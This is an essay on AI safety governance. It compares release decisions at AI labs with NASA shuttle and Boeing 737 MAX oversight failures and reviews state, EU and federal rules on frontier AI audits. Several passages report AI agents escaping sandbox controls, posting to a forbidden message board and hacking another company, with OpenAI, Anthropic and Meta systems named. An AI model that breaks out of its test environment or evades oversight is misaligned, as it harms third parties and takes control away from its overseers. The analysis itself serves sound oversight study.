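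Boeing still had most of its delegated powers at the start of 2026. In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years from June, and in September it partly restored a power it had taken away after the crashes, that of certifying that a new aircraft is safe to fly before an airline receives it. Boeing and the FAA began certifying some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks, which lets the FAA compare the results. If its inspectors regularly find more faults in their weeks than Boeing's employees find in theirs, Boeing's checks are probably too lenient.

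### What went wrong in each case

In all three cases some people knew of the danger and didn't get the warning to someone who would stop the flight, but few of them seem to have thought they were hiding anything. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls the way information gets lost between the layers of an organisation "structural secrecy", according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*. Mulloy thought he had resolved a technical dispute at the right level. The OpenAI staff who saw their agents' message board in May and June 2026 may have thought much the same.

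Boisjoly and Thompson did speak up, so telling people to speak up won't solve this. Lucas, the head of the Marshall centre, heard about the dispute only from Mulloy and Reinartz, who said everyone had ended up agreeing. He testified that he would have objected to the launch if he had known how many engineers opposed it. A company can decide in advance which disagreements must go to the person who approves a release, and let whoever raised the concern describe it in their own words.

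The reviewers lacked independence in different ways. Marshall's quality staff worked for the people who developed the hardware. NASA's later safety staff depended on the programmes for funding, even though their chief reported to the Administrator. Boeing's representatives had a formal duty to the FAA but relied on Boeing for their pay and careers. An AI company could make the same mistake by having its safety chief report to the board while product teams decide her staff's budgets and bonuses. Brundage and colleagues argue for outside audits by citing the poor record of companies "checking their own homework" in other industries. The FAA's difficulties suggest that outside auditors also need enough people to check the work themselves.

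Exceptions are the easiest of these problems for an auditor to find because they usually leave records. An auditor at NASA could have counted six waivers in a row for the same fault. At an AI company, an auditor might count launches that went ahead with a test unfinished, or thresholds that staff redefined after a model had reached them. A single exception may be sensible, but a company that keeps granting the same one has changed its rule without admitting it, and someone outside the project should have to approve the change.

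### Are these hand-picked disasters?

Large projects produce many warnings, and most come to nothing, so anyone who studies only disasters will find ignored warnings. Two senior officials objected to the 2006 shuttle launch, for example, and the shuttle came back safely. Few people investigate an overruled objection when nothing bad follows, and the same is true at AI companies.

The objection is weaker for the shuttle than for airliners. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, or about one in 68, so it was approving flights that carried a large risk, even though most of them went well.

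Airlines have a far better record. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated in 2024 that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977. Flying was about 39 times safer between 2018 and 2022, with one death for every 13.7 million boardings, even though that period includes both MAX crashes.

Much of this improvement happened while manufacturers' employees were doing most of the checking. In 2004 Congress's auditors reported that people and companies acting for the FAA carried out more than 90% of its certification work. Delegation is therefore compatible with a very high level of safety. It probably contributes in some ways, since it lets the engineers who know a system best check it and lets the regulator's few specialists concentrate on what is new. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that the agency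 would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

The accident record can't show how much delegation contributed to safer flying, because aircraft also gained more reliable engines, collision warnings and better-trained crews over the same decades. Independent investigators published the causes of crashes, and regulators could force every airline to fix a fault found on one aircraft. The MAX crashes suggest that delegation is most dangerous when a design is new, the company has a reason to play down the change, and the regulator does not check the design itself. The first two conditions often hold for new AI models, so an AI company has less reason than an aircraft maker to expect that checking its own work will be enough.

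## What the law now requires

Illinois will be the first American state to make AI developers hire an outside auditor. Its governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, in July 2026, and the yearly audits begin in 2028. The requirement has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). None of the three states expressly authorizes an official to stop a dangerous release. The European Union does, but its regulator could usually act only after the model was already on sale.

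The California Legislature acted first. Its *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes these two laws and Illinois's as sharing one template, with similar definitions, thresholds and structure.

In California and Illinois, the main duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a company that has used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a short report with each new model, and report serious incidents to the state.

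In September 2026 California added two laws about the auditors themselves, SB 813 and AB 1405. In the table, a dash means that the question doesn't arise or that the cited sources don't settle it.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | The same | Much the same | AI auditors | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
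| Is an outside audit compulsory? | Yes, every year | No | No | No | No, but the Code calls for outside tests of most such models |
| Against what standard? | The act's rules on frameworks, including the company's own framework | — | — | Controls needed to comply with state law | — |
| Who picks the auditor? | The company | — | — | The company, if it wants an audit | The company picks the outside testers |
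| What is published? | Framework, release reports, audit summary, redacted audit report | Framework, release reports | Framework, release reports | Criteria for verifiers; a register of auditors | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary |
| Must anyone be named as responsible? | No, but the auditor assesses how senior staff are designated and empowered | No | — | — | Code signatories assign responsibility to boards and executives |
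| Who can stop a release? | Nobody expressly | Nobody expressly | Nobody expressly | Nobody | The European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Under AB 1405, removal from the register and referral for enforcement | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
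| When does it start? | 2027; framework and audit duties in 2028 | 2026 | 2027 | Criteria due by 2028; register by 2029 | Duties in August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

### What the Illinois auditor will check

The auditor will mainly assess whether the company "substantially complied" with the act's section on frameworks. That section requires a company to follow its own framework, so much of the audit will involve checking whether it did. The auditor will also check whether the company met the section's other duties, such as sending the state summaries (normally every three months) of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company.

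The act doesn't require a company to give anyone the power to halt a release, but it does require the auditor to assess the company's internal controls in detail, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". An auditor who has to describe how much authority senior staff have will probably ask who could have stopped the last launch, and a company may be embarrassed if it has no answer.

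The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may make her read them on its premises and forbid her to take notes or copies. This protects secrets but would make 150 release records hard to compare. The act also doesn't expressly entitle her to interview staff, who may know of unrecorded decisions.

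Staff may hesitate to talk to an outside auditor. The act protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation to state or federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. California's list of people and agencies to whom employees can report is similar, and neither list includes an outside auditor or evaluator. The OpenAI researchers lost their jobs in a dispute over contacts with outsiders. If an engineer in a similar position had talked to METR, these provisions wouldn't clearly cover what she said, though other laws might protect her.

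The company chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the audit's result. These rules forbid the most obvious conflicts of interest, but a company can still replace a strict auditor the following year, which was the main reason a false pass paid better in the Larkspur example. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract or free access to models would disqualify an auditor. The Illinois General Assembly also didn't provide for random assignment, rotation or back-checks.

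Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If those officials ask for the report, the company may still give them a redacted version. The company must describe and justify its redactions as far as secrecy permits. The law does not explicitly give the auditor a right to tell readers how the redactions affect the audit's conclusions. Apollo has that right in its voluntary pilot at OpenAI, which in this respect protects readers more than the law does.

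An unfavorable audit doesn't stop a launch or automatically lead to a fine. But a company's failure to follow its own framework is a violation, and a report documenting that failure would give the attorney general evidence to begin building a case. The act requires a company to hire an auditor every year but sets no deadline for finishing the report, so a finding about a launch in March 2028 might not reach the public until 2029.

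The closest thing to a ban on release is a filing requirement. From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement lists the company's owners, addresses and contact people. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

### Following a framework and having a good one

California and Illinois both require a framework to cover ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the security of model weights and risks from internal use. The company must describe how it "approaches" each one, but it sets the thresholds itself and decides what happens when a model crosses them.

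Suppose a company commits in its framework to have its chief executive consider the results of cyber tests before each release. Its model then breaks into 18 of 20 simulated networks, and the chief executive considers the result for ten minutes and releases the model. An honest auditor would have to report that the company followed its framework. An adequacy review, as Homewood and colleagues describe it, would assess whether the framework was good enough to control the risk, but neither state requires one.

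A company with better rules can also change them. Both states give it 30 days after a material change to publish the change and a justification. Suppose instead that Larkspur's framework forbids release if a model succeeds in at least five of 20 attempted break-ins. On 1 March the model succeeds in six. Larkspur raises the limit to ten that afternoon, releases the model on 15 March and publishes the new limit on 30 March, within the 30 days.

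Larkspur seems to have complied, as long as the framework allowed management to make the change. The public would have had some warning, because the report accompanying the release must summarise the risk assessment and its results. But Larkspur wouldn't have had to publish its new rule until two weeks after the launch.

The duty may discourage companies from making precise promises. Anthropic once finished a round of tests three days after its own deadline. A similar delay could now count as a violation, but a company that had promised to test "when appropriate" could hardly ever be late. Fines depend on the severity of the violation, so a court would probably be lenient about a three-day delay, but a company's lawyers would still have a reason to prefer the vaguer wording.

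There is still a good case for starting with companies' adherence to their own frameworks, since an auditor can often check it. Legislators don't know what score makes a model too dangerous, and a limit written into a statute could be badly wrong within a year. Publishing the frameworks also lets critics compare them and point out the weak ones.

Both states have one rule that might indirectly cover adequacy. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. If Larkspur told the public that its cyber risk was under control while relying on the ten-minute decision, the attorney general could argue that the statement was misleading. Larkspur could defend itself under both laws by arguing that it made the statement in good faith and that the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

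In June 2025, New York's legislature passed an earlier, stricter version of the RAISE Act that forbade releasing a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor replaced this ban with an approach closer to California's. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the amended act with the laws that mainly require developers to assess and disclose their risks.

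California also weakened its own proposals. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a mid-2025 draft of SB 53 would have required yearly third-party audits from 2030, leaving time for an auditing industry to grow. The enacted law does not require audits. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* reports that initial proposals would have required a "kill switch" for certain AI.

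The law California passed only requires a developer to describe how it approaches using third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and to disclose how far they were involved in assessing each new model. This isn't much stronger than the Seoul commitment to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part, except that a company can now be fined for a false statement.

### Who will do the audits

Illinois's audit requirement starts two years earlier than California's draft would have, and there may not be enough auditors. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argued in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the state had required an audit by a profession that doesn't exist. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but those who audit frontier developers have not yet agreed on any. An accounting firm could use its standards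 for checking controls and hire specialists for the rest, which the act allows.

California's two newer laws are meant to develop the auditing profession. SB 813 (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write criteria for "independent verification organisations" by 1 January 2028. The agency will consider whether an applicant has technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and stays free of control by the companies it assesses. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing organisations that misrepresent their work or lose their independence.

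Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, called the law a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments. The description is fair, but the framework is voluntary. The law expressly doesn't require anyone to hire a verifier or undergo an audit before releasing a model.

A developer might volunteer for an audit because it could help in court. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. This is much weaker than the partial protection from liability that Freedman proposed. It also gives a company less reason to look for an easy certificate, since a judge or jury can still give the certificate little weight.

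The final version also narrowed what counts as an audit. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier draft included assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as well as audits of compliance with state law. The enacted definition covers only controls, processes and systems necessary to comply with state law. For a frontier developer, that law is largely SB 53, so the auditor would be checking the company against its own framework. A verifier could still offer a broader assessment, but it would not count as a covered audit under the law.

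AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, no unregistered person may sell or conduct a covered audit, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public will be able to report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor and refer the case for enforcement. In the earlier formula, this increases an auditor's loss if someone catches a false pass.

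Legislators removed a useful protection from an earlier version of the bill, which would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. According to the final digest, auditors are now barred from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. A general ban on relationships that would impair an auditor's independence might still cover some recent employees. But an auditor who hopes to join the company could write a favorable report and apply for a job as soon as the audit ends.

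### Europe's duty to control the risk

The EU AI Act (2024) requires the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties don't depend on what the company has promised, so a company that faithfully followed a weak safety framework could still break the law.

Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). A company that doesn't sign it must demonstrate compliance another way. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

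That chapter generally requires independent outsiders to test a model in addition to the company's own staff. A company can skip the outside tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the company searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days. A company that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Because the outsiders evaluate the model, a company could satisfy the rule without anyone checking how it decided whether to release it.

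The Code is more demanding about who is responsible inside the company. It divides the work into four parts:

- **Oversight.** A board, or another suitably independent body, supervises how the company manages systemic risk.
- **Ownership.** Named parts of management are responsible for controlling particular risks.
- **Support and monitoring.** At least one senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, helps the owners and checks on them. This executive can't also run the research or products that create the risk.
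- **Assurance.** An internal auditor or similar person tells the oversight body whether the system is working, with outside help where appropriate.

This closely resembles the three lines model. It would separate some of the jobs that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer combines, and it may explain why OpenAI's Irish subsidiary has a board that oversees systemic risk. But the Code doesn't require one person to sign each release. A signatory promises to go ahead only if the risk is acceptable, which the company decides for itself.

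Signatories also review at least once a year whether they followed their frameworks and whether the frameworks are still adequate. The American audits do not assess adequacy, although in Europe the company may do so without an outsider.

The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. This is the clearest power to halt a model in any of these laws. However, the Commission doesn't approve models before release, so a developer can launch one and contest any objections afterward. The power is also less useful for the internal tests that caused so much trouble in 2026, because the EU AI Act focuses on models that a company puts on the European market.

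Europe's fines can also be much larger. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the European maximum would be $600 million, or 200 times the highest Illinois fine for one repeated violation. In the earlier example, Larkspur would save $200 million by not delaying its model. Even if a $1 million fine were certain, it would barely affect that decision. The American penalties could add up if a court counted many violations, and the bad publicity might cost more than the fine.

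### The White House Accord and federal law

President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary. It has provisions on internal controls and on two things that safety frameworks often lack, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding", while KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* describes it as nonbinding.

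A company that ignored the accord would risk embarrassment and the government's displeasure, but the accord itself imposes no fine. The accord may still have had some effect, since OpenAI linked its November agreements with outside evaluators to it. However, none of those agreements is clearly an audit of OpenAI's release decisions. Similarly, a board committee could be a group that can order a halt or one that receives a quarterly presentation.

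Federal law could also weaken the states' requirements. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, but Congress can override one, and SB 53 by its own terms doesn't apply where federal law preempts it.

Illinois lets a developer comply with a designated federal rule instead of the state act, but only if the federal rule also requires substantially equivalent independent audits. California's similar provision covers only incident reporting. The Illinois condition would not preserve the audit requirement if Congress overrode the state's law altogether. If Congress did so without requiring audits itself, it would remove the only yearly audit requirement described here before the first audit had taken place.

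### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

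The reported claims are public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably harms or endangers the community, and unfair competition, which in California includes unfair and deceptive business practices. Both rest on general law much older than SB 53, which left such remedies in place.

The state's case depends heavily on whether OpenAI should have seen the attack coming. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reported that Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI's own account gives this some support, since its staff had seen agents using a forbidden message board weeks earlier. But staff who saw an agent break rules in a hacking test didn't necessarily foresee an attack on another company, and OpenAI can argue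 that the danger is much clearer in hindsight.

According to KPBS, California alleges that OpenAI privately admitted to state officials that its agents had escaped its control more than 80 times in tests. The state says this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers have found.

The figure is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a loss of control. The figure could include anything from an agent sending a question to a public chatbot to an agent breaking into a server. It would also help to know how many tests OpenAI ran and whether the incidents became more or less common after July.

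If the allegation is true, OpenAI may not have had to report most of those incidents under SB 53. The law counts a loss of control as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. An agent could escape from a sandbox dozens of times without meeting either definition. California gives companies 15 days to report an incident and Illinois gives them 72 hours, but a shorter deadline has no effect on an incident if the legal definition excludes it.

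The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has told the state. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September, and his office says the company has not answered detailed questions about the attacks. The state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so. He also said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports published since the attack.

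Pusateri's complaint has some merit. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. California relied partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, so a company that had published less might have been harder to sue. The case could make other companies less open if they come to the same conclusion. A law that required every developer to report the same kinds of incident would reduce the advantage of staying silent. But voluntary disclosure can't reasonably protect a company from liability for what it discloses, and the state alleges that OpenAI withheld a good deal.

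Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers risky. KPBS reported that the state is also seeking monetary damages. The order could go well beyond a fine under SB 53. For example, a judge might forbid certain tests until OpenAI had installed particular safeguards, or require an outside monitor to confirm that it had, though reports of the filing don't say that California asked for either.

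The claims are untested. California courts have accepted public nuisance claims over products, most notably against makers of lead paint, but that case took nearly two decades and ended in a settlement. A judge would also have to decide whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough, which the Illinois audit does not assess. Experts have reached little agreement on what good enough means.

If the lawsuit proceeds, California can seek internal documents and question OpenAI's staff under oath, which might produce useful information well before any judgment. The state's lawyers could ask who let the hacking tests resume on 7 July, a question METR's investigation didn't cover. But a settlement or confidentiality order might keep the answer from the public.
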